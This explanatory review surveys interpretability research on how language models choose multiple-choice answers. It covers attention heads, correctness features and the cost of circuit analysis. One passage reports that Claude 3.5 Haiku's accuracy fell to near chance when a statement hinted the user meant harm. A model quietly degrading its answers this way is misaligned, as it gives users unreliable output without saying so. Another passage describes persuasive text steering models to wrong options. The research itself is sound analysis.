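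The comparison also omits the two label sets on which Qwen2.5-VL was least accurate, compass directions (65%) and nouns such as "key" and "desk" (61%). If the four heads still had large margins on these sets, poor attention to the labels couldn't be the main reason for the errors.

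## Heads that attend to option text instead of labels

A correct-letter head can attend to the right label only if the final position already encodes something like "third item", so some earlier component must move that information there from the options.

Heads that attend to the option texts are the natural candidates. By the last token of "sunlight", the model has processed the question, the label and the whole option, so the vector there can contain an estimate of whether that option is correct. Researchers have found such heads in several models and given them three different names.

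### Content gatherers in Chinchilla

Lieberum and colleagues looked for the missing components with path patching. They took a component's output at the final position of a second prompt and passed it only into the query of a correct-letter head. They then measured how much that head's attention moved to the label that was correct in the second prompt. Six heads had the strongest effects.

Three of these heads (L19 H51, L24 H18 and L26 H20), which the paper calls content gatherers, attend from the final position to the last tokens of the correct option's text. L24 H18 had the largest and most consistent effect, which explains its large total effect. The content gatherers sometimes divide their attention between the ends of two options. A correct-letter head would then get a query that points partly to each option, which could be one reason the queries are much more spread out than the keys.

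The other three heads (L26 H32, L32 H26 and L35 H56) attend mostly to the last two tokens of the prompt, so they can't be getting the choice from the options. Lieberum and colleagues speculate that they clean up or amplify the information the content gatherers have brought. That is possible for all three, but L26 H32 runs in parallel with L26 H20 in the same layer, so it could amplify only the output of the two earlier heads.

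This part of the analysis is preliminary. It shows that the content gatherers influence where the correct-letter heads attend, but it doesn't test whether the three of them together determine the answer. It's also unsettled which heads belong to the group, because the paper elsewhere counts L28 H23, which isn't among the six, as a content gatherer.

The paper also leaves open how a content gatherer finds the right option. It suggests, as pure speculation, that the query is a compressed version of the question and that each option's text is summarised separately at its end. The head itself would then match "renewable source of energy" with the summary of "sunlight". Alternatively, earlier layers could already have made the comparison and marked "sunlight" as the right answer, so the head would only need to look for the mark.

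### Select-and-copy heads and the QK-score

Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2024), in *Listening to the Wise Few*, started from the options instead of working backwards from the output. They treated each attention head as if it were answering the question by itself, and checked how often it was right. For head $h$ in layer $l$, the QK-score of option $i$ is

$$S^{(l,h)}_i = q_N^{(l,h)} \cdot k_{t_i}^{(l,h)}$$

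where $q_N$ is the query at the final position and $k_{t_i}$ is the key at the end-of-line token after option $i$. The option with the highest score is the head's answer. Select-and-copy heads are the ones that do this well.

The score leaves out one step of the real computation. Llama and many other models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position before taking the dot product. The result then depends on the distance between the two tokens as well as on their content. Suppose a query and a key match perfectly in a two-dimensional plane, and RoPE rotates that plane by 0.05 radians per token. If the option ends 10 tokens before the final position, the match keeps $\cos(0.5)$, or 88%, of its value. If it ends 40 tokens before, the match becomes $\cos(2) = -0.42$, so the head would favour the nearer option for no good reason.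 (A real head has many such planes, and most of them rotate far more slowly.)

Taking the dot product before the rotation removes this distortion, but the option with the highest QK-score isn't always the one that gets the most attention in the model. The paper's results suggest that leaving out RoPE isn't critical, although its abstract says it is. In Llama 3.1 8B without examples, the best head gets 63.4% on MMLU by QK-score and 62.7% by actual attention. The gap is larger on HellaSwag (63.4% against 59.5%), but on CosmosQA, a reading comprehension test, actual attention does very slightly better.

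#### Which heads do well

For each benchmark, Tulchinskii and colleagues used 500 questions to choose the best head and 9,500 others to test it. They also added two options that are never right, "None of the above" and "I don't know", which help tell heads apart. With four options, a head that always picks the last one scores 25%, the same as a head that guesses. With the two extra options, the head that always picks the last one scores almost 0% and the head that guesses scores about 17%, while heads that can answer the questions keep most of their accuracy.

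In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, the most reliable heads are in layers 12 to 21. Four of them (L16 H19, L17 H26, L17 H29 and L18 H9) beat the model's own output on all four benchmarks and also rank high on synthetic questions that need no knowledge. L17 H24 is in the top 1% on each benchmark.

Attention to the ends of options isn't enough to identify these heads. The paper also ranks heads without using the correct answers. It multiplies how much attention a head gives to the ends of the options by how often the head picks an option other than the one it picks most. L16 H19 ranks near the top, but so do some heads with low accuracy.

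#### Better than the model's own answer

A single head often does better than the whole model. The results below are percentages for Llama 3.1 8B without examples in the prompt. HaluDialogue asks for the best reply in a dialogue. PriDe estimates how much a model favours each letter regardless of the options, and corrects the model's output for this bias.

| Benchmark | Model's letter | Model's letter with PriDe | Best head |
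|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 59.0 | 62.4 | 63.4 |
| CosmosQA | 80.6 | 84.7 | 84.0 |
| HellaSwag | 38.8 | 63.0 | 63.4 |
| HaluDialogue | 51.2 | 58.3 | 57.0 |

The most extreme case is Llama 3.1 70B on HaluDialogue, where the model's letter is right 18.9% of the time and the best head is right 68.7% of the time.

Tulchinskii and colleagues interpret such gaps as knowledge in the middle layers that the later layers fail to pass on. The PriDe column supports a more modest reading for Llama 3.1 8B. Correcting the model's bias towards certain letters closes nearly the whole gap, so the output does contain the right choice, but the bias hides it. Giving the model five solved examples has a similar effect, raising its MMLU score to 63.7%, against 62.0% for the best head. The head keeps a clear advantage only on HaluDialogue (67.0% against 61.3%).

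PriDe doesn't help every model, though. In Llama 2 7B without examples, it lowers the MMLU score from 27% to 16%, while the best head gets 34%. The choice of head also matters. In Llama 3.1 8B, heads chosen on synthetic questions, without labelled benchmark data, get 61.7% on MMLU but only 49.1% on HellaSwag.

The later layers ruin some good answers but also correct some wrong ones. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on outputs of its R1 model, the best head was right and the model wrong on 8.0% of MMLU questions, and the reverse happened on 6.1%.

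#### What happens without these heads

A head can have a good QK-score even if the model doesn't use it. To test whether the model uses such heads, Tulchinskii and colleagues set the outputs of all heads with above-chance QK-scores to zero. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B dropped to near chance, while removing the same number of random heads reduced it much less.

This shows that the model depends on something in this set of heads. It's weaker evidence about option selection, because the set includes every head that beats chance, mostly in the middle layers, and removing many middle-layer heads could disrupt many other functions. Removing random heads from the same layers would be a fairer comparison. In the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B and in the DeepSeek model, removing random heads was sometimes about as harmful as removing the select-and-copy heads. Tulchinskii and colleagues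 suggest that other heads may take part in the decision in tuned models.

The "copy" part of the name is also less well supported, because the QK-score measures only selection. A head that copies the chosen option must also move that option's identity to the final position, and the paper doesn't analyse the values or the OV circuit.

#### The claim about label symbols

According to the abstract, these heads are invariant to label symbols, as one would expect if they select options by their text. This would be an important difference from Chinchilla's correct-letter heads, which work less well with random letters.

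However, the appendix reports results with different labels only for the synthetic questions and only for two models. In Llama 2 7B, the four best heads become less accurate with new symbols, although L12 H0 stays stable. L5 H11 does well with one set of punctuation marks but much worse with the ordinary labels A to D. In Llama 3 8B, the accuracy of the best heads varies considerably less. The evidence therefore supports robustness to label changes in Llama 3 8B, at least on an easy task, but contradicts invariance in Llama 2 7B.

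The task is also a poor test of whether a head selects options by meaning. As in Chinchilla's synthetic questions, the right option repeats a word from the question, so a head could find it by matching that word. The abstract describes the synthetic task as having no surface overlap, which doesn't fit the version in the paper. Relabelled MMLU questions would be a much better test.

#### Is the label token useless?

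Tulchinskii and colleagues also calculated the score with the key at the label instead of at the end of the line. They found the label "almost useless" without examples in the prompt, which they call consistent with the Chinchilla study.

Lieberum and colleagues used prompts without examples, and their correct-letter heads attended overwhelmingly to the labels. These heads should do well on a label-based QK-score, since each head's query matches the key at the correct label.

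The remark may refer to the causal mask, but the mask gives no reason to expect a low QK-score. Although it prevents the key at C from encoding whether C is right, the score also depends on the query, which in Chinchilla carries the information about the right answer.

Both measurements may still be correct, because the models and the prompts differ. Chinchilla's prompts identified the task as multiple choice and ended with an open bracket, so the next token had to be a letter. The Llama prompts had no instructions and ended with "Answer:", after which a model might write a letter, with or without a space before it, or the text of the answer. With five examples, which make the format clear, the label score becomes good for some heads. This suggests that Llama 3.1 8B has heads that can look up a label, but do so only when the prompt makes it clear that the answer should be a label.

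The format can't be the whole explanation. Without examples, Llama 3.1 8B still gives the right letter on 59% of MMLU questions with six options. If no head finds the right label on such prompts, the letter must come from somewhere else. The end of the option text is a good candidate, since it comes after the label and can contain a copy of the letter. Llama would then be using the copying route, which seems very unlikely to be the main one in Chinchilla. Comparing the two label scores on the same model, with and without an open bracket at the end, would help settle this.

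### Decision heads

In their study of persuasion, Sun and colleagues give the most detailed account of how such a head chooses an option. They gave models factual questions with four options, labelled A to D, and added a passage arguing for a wrong option. In the example prompt, this could be a paragraph in favour of coal. They then looked for heads that could undo the passage's effect.

The experiment takes a head's output at the final position from a run without the passage and inserts it into the run with the passage. It includes only cases in which the passage switched the model from the right answer to the wrong one the passage argued for, and in which the model clearly preferred its answer both with and without the passage. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, head 24 in layer 17 (L17 H24) restores 47 percentage points of the right answer's probability, while the next-best head restores 12. The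 other models, Gemma 3 12B, Olmo 2 7B and Qwen3 4B, each have one or two such heads.

Sun and colleagues then inserted only the attention weights from the run without the passage, and left the values as they were:

| Head | Whole output (points) | Attention only (points) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, L17 H24 | 47 | 42 | 89% |
| Gemma 3, L29 H11 | 66 | 57 | 87% |
| Olmo 2, L18 H19 | 36 | 27 | 74% |
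| Qwen3, L24 H31 | 36 | 28 | 78% |
| Qwen3, L24 H29 | 28 | 20 | 70% |

Most of the passage's effect comes from moving the head's attention from the end of the correct option to the end of the wrong one. The information the head reads there matters less.

The passage usually names the wrong option, so a decision head might just be following a repeated name. To check this, Sun and colleagues replaced the names with descriptions, such as "the Father of History" for Herodotus. The models were then persuaded less often, but the same heads still had the largest effects in all four models.

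#### The routing feature

Sun and colleagues asked whether a single direction on the query side and one on the key side are enough to reproduce a decision head's attention scores. With $r$ for the residual stream at the final position and $r_j$ for the stream at token $j$, both just before the decision head's layer, their approximation is

$$\text{score}_j \approx (u_q \cdot r)\; c\; (u_k \cdot r_j)$$

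Here $u_q$ and $u_k$ are the two learned directions and $c$ is a positive constant. (This again leaves out RoPE, which matters little here: without it, each head still gives the most attention to the same option on at least 94% of prompts.)

Within one prompt, the first two factors are the same for every option. As long as $u_q \cdot r$ is positive, it changes only how sharply the head concentrates its attention. The ranking of the options depends entirely on $u_k \cdot r_j$, a single number for each option that the paper calls the option-routing feature.

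Suppose this number is 0.2, 0.5, 2.0 and 0.3 at the ends of options A to D, and the first two factors multiply to 1.5. The softmax over the four options then gives the first row below. The second row shows the result when a persuasive passage raises the number for B to 2.6. The third row uses the same numbers as the first, but with the query half as strong.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
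| No passage | 5% | 8% | 80% | 6% |
| Passage in favour of B | 2% | 68% | 28% | 2% |
| No passage, weaker query | 14% | 17% | 54% | 15% |

The weaker query makes the choice less decisive but can't change which option wins.

This is almost the opposite of a correct-letter head, whose query has to change with the answer. In a decision head, an average query would be enough, because the keys already contain the ranking.

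The approximation assumes part of this conclusion, because Sun and colleagues required $u_q \cdot r$ to be positive on every training prompt, so the query could not change the ranking. The better evidence is that the restricted version still works on new questions, where $u_q \cdot r$ was also always positive. On the factual questions, the token it ranks first gets, on average, only 0.2 to 7 percentage points less of the head's actual attention than the token the head attends to most.

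They also changed the feature directly, by removing it from all the keys that the decision heads use and then adding eight standard deviations of it at the end of one target option. Each of the four options was the target in turn, so the model would select the target 25% of the time if the change had no effect. The actual rate was 56% in Llama, 76% in Gemma, 88% in Olmo and 90% in Qwen. Using a random direction instead left it at 25%. These results show that the feature can control the choice, but they are weaker evidence of how much it normally does, because eight standard deviations is well beyond normal variation.

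#### Where the ranking comes from

The persuasive passage comes before the options, so tokens in the options can attend to it. Sun and colleagues edited the passages, for example by replacing "Nigeria" with "a country", and patched attention-layer outputs at the option tokens between the original and edited versions. The patches with the largest effects were usually several layers before the decision heads. They changed both the routing feature and the answer. When the team held the decision heads' attention fixed, much of the effect on the answer disappeared.

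They then chose eight earlier heads in each model that attend to the passage and patched all eight at once. In Llama, this reproduced 72% of the difference between the two versions in one direction and 46% in the other. In Gemma, it reproduced 12% and 63%, so the eight heads clearly don't account for all of the difference.

This evidence favours the idea that the decision head finds the right option by a mark on it, rather than by a query that matches the question. At least under persuasion, earlier layers change the representation of the options, and the decision head responds to that change. Ordinary questions might work differently, because the model has to judge whether "sunlight" is correct from its own knowledge instead of taking a preference from the prompt.

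#### What a decision head copies

Sun and colleagues found that three dimensions explain 85% of the variance in L17 H24's output. The fourth adds less than 2%. Patching only the first three restores 50 percentage points of probability, slightly more than patching the whole output, and patching the rest of the output restores none.

In these dimensions the outputs form four clusters, one for each option. When persuasion succeeds, the output jumps from one cluster to another instead of drifting towards the middle. (The clear preferences required of every case make such jumps more likely, since close calls are excluded.)

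The same four clusters already exist at the option tokens, before the head acts. When Sun and colleagues applied Llama's OV circuit to the average vector at each option's tokens, the result had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the head's output for that option. A match this close is expected when the head attends almost only to one option, because its output is by definition a weighted average of such vectors. The earlier clusters are more informative, because they show that the head can copy the option's identity without having to compute it.

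As with Chinchilla's keys, this identity could be the option's place or its letter, because the labels were always A to D in their usual order. If it means the letter, later layers could output it without looking at the labels at all. If it means the place, they still need something like a correct-letter head. (Llama 3 does also have heads that attend to labels.)

#### Evidence instead of persuasion

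A head that matters for persuasion might play no role in normal answers. Sun and colleagues therefore used BBQ, a social bias benchmark in which a question cannot be answered until extra context is added, at which point the model should change its answer. They inserted each head's output from the prompt with the extra context into the prompt without it, and counted how often the model switched from "cannot be determined" to the right answer.

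| Head | Rank in its model | Switched to the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, L17 H24 | 1 | 45% |
| Gemma 3, L29 H11 | 1 | 47% |
| Olmo 2, L18 H19 | 2 | 40% |
| Qwen3, L24 H29 | 1 | 6% |
| Qwen3, L24 H31 | 3 | 1% |

The ranks are out of 768 to 1,152 heads, so this is strong evidence that decision heads have a general role in choosing an option.

Qwen's low rates are consistent with this. On the ambiguous prompts, Qwen prefers "cannot be determined" by 22.8 logits on average. Patching L24 H29 reduces this lead by 11.3 logits and patching L24 H31 reduces it by 8.7, but the experiment patched only one head at a time. If the two effects added up, patching both would shrink the lead to 2.8 logits, and many more answers would probably change. On the persuasion questions, patching both heads restored 80 points of probability, more than the sum of the 28 and 36 points they restored separately.

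### How the types of head compare

The main differences are in what determines the target and what the head adds to the final position:

| Type | Attends to | What selects the target | What it writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct-letter head | Label of the chosen option | A query that changes with the answer, matched with the label's key | A higher logit for that letter |
| Content gatherer | Last tokens of the chosen option's text | Unknown | Information that directs the queries of correct-letter heads |
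| Select-and-copy head | End of the line after the chosen option | A match between query and key, with no account of what each contributes | Not measured |
| Decision head | Mostly the end of the line after the chosen option | A one-dimensional feature in the keys | A three-dimensional code for the option |

The last three may well be one type of head under different names. Sun and colleagues consider decision heads much closer to content gatherers than to correct-letter heads. The difference between the last word of an option and the line break after it seems minor, and Tulchinskii and colleagues found that the full stop after an option works about as well as the line break.

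L17 H24, the decision head in Llama 3 8B Instruct, has the same number as the head that is in the top 1% on every benchmark in Llama 3.1 8B. Head numbers are arbitrary, so this match would mean nothing if the two models had unrelated weights. Other heads match too. Tulchinskii and colleagues list 17 heads that are in the top 5% on all four benchmarks, all in layers 14 to 19. Of the ten heads with the largest effects on persuasion in Llama 3, seven are in those layers, and four of the seven are on the list (L14 H5, L17 H24, L17 H26 and L18 H20). Those layers have 192 heads, so the expected overlap by chance is about $7 \times 17/192 \approx 0.6$ heads. It seems likely that the two models share these heads and that both teams found them.

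How the heads select an option remains unclear. Tulchinskii and colleagues describe a semantic match between query and key, which resembles the speculation about Chinchilla's content gatherers. With the routing feature, nearly all the information is in the key instead. A high QK-score is compatible with either explanation, because it shows only that the product of query and key is largest at the right option.

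A simple test would be to recalculate the QK-scores with one average query for all questions. If a head compares the question with each option, its accuracy should fall sharply, because the average query isn't specific to any question. If earlier layers have already marked the right option, the head's accuracy should barely change.

### Two different tetrahedra

The four clusters in a decision head's output form a tetrahedron, as do the keys of Chinchilla's correct-letter heads. Having four options is nearly enough to produce this shape, so the similarity is weak evidence that the heads do the same thing.

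In a correct-letter head, the tetrahedron's corners are the keys at the labels, so the tetrahedron helps determine where the head attends. In a decision head, the tetrahedron describes what the head writes after selecting an option. The selection needs only one dimension, along which the head picks the option with the highest value. The options' order along this dimension changes from question to question, but each corner of the output tetrahedron always represents the same option.

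The two kinds of head could still be part of one circuit. A correct-letter head needs a query that points to one of four corners, and a decision head writes one of four codes to the final position, where later heads can use it in their queries. In Chinchilla, path patching shows that content gatherers influence the correct-letter heads' queries, but Lieberum and colleagues didn't examine the geometry of what they write. In Llama 3, Sun and colleagues mapped the decision head's output but didn't trace it into the query of any later head that attends to labels.

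## Whether each option is judged as it is read

How a head finds the right option text depends on where the model judges the options. The model could judge each option while reading it and store the result at the end of the option's text as a correct-answer feature, a direction in the residual stream along which right options score higher than wrong ones. Alternatively, a head at the final position could compare the options with the question.

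The head that reads the option texts can use the same query for every question if the model has already judged and marked each option while reading it. If the model instead compares the options with the question later, the head's query has to contain the question's criterion, such as "renewable source of energy".

A correct-letter head can't use either method by itself, because the label C comes before "sunlight". If its query matched a mark of correctness on the labels, the head could attend to D instead, since D comes after "sunlight" and its vector can carry information about whether that option is right. Wong and colleagues found such a trace on a colour-copying task, where the vector at a label depended on whether the previous option was right.

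So the correct-letter head's query needs a pointer to the third option in either case. If the comparison happens late, the criterion must also be present at the final position, and some of it could end up in the query too.

### Correctness signals after each option

Wong and colleagues argue that models judge the options early. They divide the task into evaluating each option, selecting a winner, and binding the winner to its symbol. They study these three steps in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, using 2,365 ARC-Easy questions and 100 colour questions of the form "This object is white. What color is this object?"

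For the first step, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads one direction in the residual stream, to predict from the line break after each option whether the model would choose that option. The probe did badly in early layers, improved through the middle layers and stayed good until the end. A probe trained only on ARC-Easy also separated right from wrong colours perfectly, from layer 12 of 28 in Llama and layer 20 of 36 in Qwen. The signal is therefore not specific to science questions, but it may reflect whether an option fits the question more than whether it is true, since the right colour also appears in the question.

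For the second step, they trained a probe to predict the winning option from activations at the line break after the last option, or at the tokens of "Answer: (". They then shuffled the labels without retraining the probe, a test that could also have separated position from letter in Chinchilla. In the middle layers, the probe at the line break still predicted the winner's position but not its letter, while in late layers the probe at the end of the prompt predicted the letter but not the position. These results fit the separate item-number variable in *MIB* and suggest that the winner's position is available before the model reaches the word "Answer".

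#### Which of these signals the model uses

A probe can detect information that the model never uses, so Wong and colleagues also patched along the probe directions. Their faithfulness score is 0 if the patch doesn't change the original letter's logit and 1 if the patch fully restores it.

Suppose option C, "sunlight", is right in the original prompt, and the second version swaps the texts "coal" and "sunlight", so that A is right. One patch changes only the correctness values at the line breaks after these two options in the second version. The line break after "coal", now option C, gets the value that "sunlight" had in the original, and the line break after "sunlight" gets the value that "coal" had. This restored 75% of the change in C's logit in Llama and 38% in Qwen. When the second version swapped the labels instead of the texts, the same kind of patch restored 87% in Llama and 45% in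 Qwen.

Matching the values by text, so that "sunlight" got its own value back, had almost no effect in three of the four cases and a negative effect (−0.28) in the fourth. Wong and colleagues infer that the feature is tied to the symbol. A simpler explanation is that "sunlight" is right in both versions, so this patch mostly replaces one high value with another. Only the first patch moves the mark to a different option. On this reading, the result is good causal evidence for a correctness mark, at least in Llama. In Qwen, more than half of the effect must come from something else.

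Replacing the whole vector after each option gave another informative result. When the labels were swapped and the vectors matched by text, the score was 1.02 in Llama and 0.76 in Qwen. The label in front of "sunlight" was now A, so a pointer to "third item" would have led to A. The patch raised C instead, so the vector after the option text must contain the old letter. Later heads could output that letter directly, or use it to find the label C. In these models, then, the information that reaches the final position probably isn't only an item number. (The score tracks only C's logit, not its lead over A.)

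The evidence for an early winner is weaker. Patching the winner probe's directions had a negligible effect at the last line break and at "Answer", and the effect rose sharply only at the colon and the open bracket. Wong and colleagues conclude that the earlier signals don't control the answer by themselves. Perhaps the model reads the marks directly from the separate options and never uses the winner signal at the end of the list. The winner probe may also have found directions that only correlate with the ones the model uses.

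### The correct-answer feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Kamath and colleagues found correct-answer features in Haiku without training a probe for correctness. In their question about the year the Second World War ended, these features at "1945" interact with the constant part of the query and with query features that are active when the prompt calls for a multiple-choice answer. Neither depends on the question's topic, so the query is fixed, as the marking account predicts.

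They then weakened the correct-answer features on the right option and injected them into a wrong one, and the model's answer changed accordingly. The steered tokens ran from one option's text to the start of the next option's text, so they included the next option's label.

Their hypothesis for the whole process has four steps:

1. The letter B is copied from its label to the token "1945".
2. A correct-answer feature becomes active at "1945".
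3. A head at the final position finds this feature and retrieves the letter B.
4. Later heads use the retrieved B to attend to the label B.

If the fourth step is right, the query of a correct-letter head in Haiku encodes letter identity. The whole-vector patches in Llama and Qwen are consistent with this, but the steering experiments mainly support the second and third steps.

#### How an option could get its mark

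The correct-answer features at "1945" seem to come from features for 1945 as the year the war ended, combined with features for "end of World War II" in the question. Kamath and colleagues couldn't trace the correct-answer features further, because the relevant inputs were in the part of the activations that their features don't capture.

Their results on yes-or-no questions suggest how a model might judge each option as it reads it. When Haiku reads "The color of a banana is yellow?", certain heads attend from "yellow" back to "banana" because the two fit together. With "red" in place of "yellow", a different set of heads attends to "banana" because the two don't fit. The outputs of these heads lead to features for correct or false statements. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of both sets changed the answer from yes to no.

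The same could happen in a list of options. Each option's text would supply the query and the question would supply the key, so the model would compare the two at the option instead of at the final position.

#### When the mark and the answer disagree

In November 2025, Purvi Goel and colleagues at Anthropic published preliminary results on a case in which Haiku answers wrongly even though it has marked the right option. They added a statement before each of 129 two-option questions, suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 48.1%. This is close to chance, so the statement seems to make Haiku's answers unrelated to which option is correct, rather than reliably wrong.

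With the statement present, the correct-answer feature was weaker overall but still more active on the right option in about 93% of cases, which suggests that the statement usually did not change Haiku's judgement of the options. The heads that normally attend to the right option attended to it less, because a query feature associated with refusing a request and offering an alternative interacted with harm-detection features in the keys. That query feature had almost no interaction with the correct-answer feature.

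Suppressing this one feature restored accuracy to 93%, and so did suppressing it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads. The two 93% figures measure different things and may not refer to the same questions. Raising the harm-detection feature on the wrong option restored accuracy to 81%, but lowering it on the right option didn't work consistently. The base model, before any post-training, still got every question right.

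These results support the idea that a mark exists, but the option with the strongest mark doesn't always win. The attention score is a sum of many terms, and a change in the query can outweigh the mark. In the routing feature of Sun and colleagues, by contrast, the persuasive passage changes the ranking of the options in the keys.

### Options before the question

The LessWrong post *“Correct Answer Features” Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities* argues that such marks can't be the only mechanism, because an option's correctness sometimes depends on later text. If the question is which of two hands wins at rock-paper-scissors and the first option is "rock", the model can't determine whether it is right before reading the second option.

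This rules out a mark that means "correct" for every option independently, but not every kind of mark. Suppose a model gives an option a score equal to its place in the list if it beats all the earlier options, and 0 otherwise. If the question asks for the largest of 40, 70, 55 and 90, the scores are 1, 2, 0 and 4, so the right answer gets the highest score. The same rule works for rock-paper-scissors. The first hand gets 1, and the second gets 2 if it wins and 0 if it loses. The model would need to keep track of the best option so far to use this rule. The rule is hypothetical, but it shows that later heads could still find the right answer by its mark.

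The post's other example, a prompt that puts the question after all the options, is harder to dismiss. The causal mask keeps information about the question out of the option vectors, so they can't contain a mark for that question. A model that answers such prompts correctly must use some method other than judging each option as it is read.

Llama 3 models often can. The post's author tested them on ARC-Easy, simple addition, vocabulary questions and a task of finding a given word among the options, and chose three combinations with at least 90% accuracy in both orders:

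- Llama 3.1 70B Instruct on ARC-Easy (98.6% with the question first, 91.8% with the options first)
- Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on vocabulary
- Llama 3.2 3B on finding the word (100% in both orders)

For each combination and each order, the author ranked the attention heads by direct effect on the correct answer and kept those that made up 80% of the total effect. The lists for the two orders were nearly identical, and the top heads ranked the same in both. The lists included heads that attend to the correct label, which resemble Chinchilla's correct-letter heads, and heads that attend to the line break after the correct option. The author also found counterparts of Chinchilla's single-letter, uniform and amplification heads.

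#### What shared heads can show

The author concludes that the models mainly use some other mechanism in both orders, since the correct-answer feature can't work when the options come first. The shared heads are weak evidence for this. A head that turns "third item" into the letter C should have a large direct effect wherever "third item" comes from. So the model could get this pointer from a mark in one order and from a late comparison in the other, and the top heads would look the same. The author concedes that a circuit with a correct-answer feature might depend on indirect effects, or share its heads with the circuit for the other order.

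A mark at the line break would directly guide the heads that attend there. When the options come before the question, something else must guide them. A single head can respond to both, for example if one term of its attention score matches a fixed query with a mark and another matches a criterion with a description of the option. So equal attention in the two orders doesn't show that the same term produced it in both.

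Requiring 90% accuracy in both orders also favours combinations of model and task in which the order makes little difference. Llama 3.1 8B gets 91.6% on ARC-Easy with the question first but only 55.2% with the options first, so the author didn't analyse it on that task. This model may rely heavily on judging the options as it reads them.

A related experiment supports this. In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) tested 21 open models of up to 9 billion parameters on reading comprehension. The question always came before the options, and the passage came either before both or after both. Average accuracy was 69.3% with the passage first. With the passage last, it was 54.5%, about the same as with no passage. The models could still recall the options, so forgetting them doesn't explain the drop.

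Ok and Lee then put the passage last, but replaced the option tokens' vectors in the middle and late layers with those from the passage-first version. Accuracy rose by 6.0 points, closing about 40% of the gap. The information that these vectors contain from earlier text therefore affects the answer. That information isn't necessarily a mark of correctness, because replacing the whole vector could also transfer a richer description of the option based on the passage.

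Conversely, they put the passage first and blocked the options from attending to it, which lowered accuracy by 26.8 points, to 42.5%. This drop probably overstates the effect of hiding the passage from the options. Accuracy is higher when the passage comes last, where the options can't attend to it either, so the blocking must disrupt something else too.

### Changing the marks and the criterion separately

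To decide between the two accounts, one would have to change the marks while keeping the criterion at the final position fixed, then do the reverse. Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) did this for a similar task in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*. Their prompts contain a list of objects and a question such as which one is a fruit. The model usually answers with the object itself, so these prompts don't require symbol binding.

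When the question comes after the list, the model compares the options with the criterion at the end of the prompt. Sen Sharma and colleagues identified 79 "filter heads" whose queries contain the criterion. When they took these queries from a prompt asking for a fruit and inserted them into a prompt asking for a vehicle, the model chose the fruit in the new list instead of the vehicle on 86% of prompts. It still did so on 80% when the first list contained no fruit, so the queries can't just contain the answer to the first prompt.

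When the question came before the list, inserting the queries had almost no effect. The model instead relied on a mark in the vectors at the right object. Sen Sharma and colleagues removed this mark by replacing the vectors at each object with vectors for the same word from a neutral text. Accuracy dropped to 46%, but it stayed at 96% when the question came last. They also put the mark on a wrong object, using vectors from a prompt in which that object was the right answer. The model then chose that object when the question came first, but the change had little effect when the question came last.

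The two routes can operate together. Queries taken from question-first prompts still transferred the criterion to question-last prompts on about 40% of attempts, so the filter heads evidently prepare a late comparison even when the model mainly uses the marks.

The filter heads' queries sometimes also contained the position of the right answer in the first list. Averaging the queries over several versions of the prompt, with the answer in different places, removed this information and raised the success rate by 7 to 10 points. Sen Sharma and colleagues suggest that later filter heads get the position from the output of earlier ones. A correct-letter head could get its pointer the same way.

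One version of the task used letters as answers and put the question after the options. In that version, preventing 45 filter heads from attending to the list reduced accuracy from 100% to 0.4%, while doing the same to 45 random heads had no effect. An accuracy of 0.4% is far below chance, so the intervention must do more than hide the right option. But the main experiment with planted marks used objects as answers, whereas ordinary multiple-choice prompts use letters and put the question first.

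The equivalent test for such a prompt would keep the options coal, oil, sunlight and natural gas and use two questions. One asks for a renewable source of energy (C) and the other for a liquid fuel (B). One would run the first question with parts of the second run inserted:

| Inserted from the run on the liquid-fuel question | If marks determine the choice | If the final position compares the options |
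|---|---|---|
| Vectors at the option texts and line breaks | B | C |
| Queries of the heads that read the option texts | C | B |

Both runs use the same options and labels, so neither patch introduces a new letter or order. The experiment would also need to check the attention of the correct-letter heads, since the answer could change without their involvement. The whole-vector patch might make "oil" look more like a liquid and less like a source of energy, which could also affect a late comparison. A second version should therefore change only the correctness direction. The patches by Wong and colleagues are close to that version, and their scores of 75% in Llama and 38% in Qwen suggest that marks matter on ordinary prompts, though to different degrees in the two models.

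## What the case shows about scaling circuit analysis

Besides the small size of the models, Lieberum and colleagues wanted to address a second weakness of earlier circuit analyses. Researchers had usually worked out which components matter, but not what information those components pass on in enough detail to predict the model's behaviour on a wider range of inputs. Whether circuit analysis scales is therefore several questions in one, and the answers for Chinchilla differ:

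| Question | Answer for Chinchilla |
|---|---|
| Do the tools run on a large model? | Yes, after a lot of engineering |
| Do they find a small set of components? | Yes, for the last part of the circuit |
| Can one say what the components represent? | Partly |
| Does the explanation predict behaviour on new inputs? | Yes for new separators, only partly for random letters |

Lieberum and colleagues write that existing techniques can be "readily applied" to a 70-billion-parameter model. But they describe their results on meaning as mixed, and their overall results as relatively noisy and at times contradictory. In an informal summary on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI alignment research, Nanda writes that nothing fundamentally broke at scale, but that the project was "a massive infra pain" and a "many month manual slog".

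### What it costs to run the tools

The infrastructure problems came from the model's size. The team first wrote code for small models, which Kramár then had to redesign extensively for large ones. Colleagues working on DeepMind's language models also had to accommodate the changes that interpretability work required.

Computing time is easier to quantify, at least for newer and smaller models. Using the bias benchmark BBQ, Sun and colleagues patched every attention head in four models of 4 to 12 billion parameters, one head at a time, on 500 pairs of prompts per model. The models have 3,968 heads in total, so this required 1,984,000 interventions. The whole study, including all its other experiments, took about 195 GPU-hours, 39 of them for generating text with Llama 3 70B. The sweep was practical partly because each patch changed only the final token, so Sun and colleagues could reuse the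 stored keys and values for the rest of the prompt and run 32 patches at once.

Running the same sweep in Chinchilla should take roughly 44 times as much computing as in Llama 3 8B, because Chinchilla has five times as many heads and almost nine times as many parameters. All the experiments on Llama 3 8B together took 25 GPU-hours. Even if the sweep had used all of that time, it would take about 1,100 GPU-hours in Chinchilla, which is a lot for a student but not for a large laboratory. This estimate assumes that the larger model runs as efficiently, which is optimistic because it has to be split across several GPUs.

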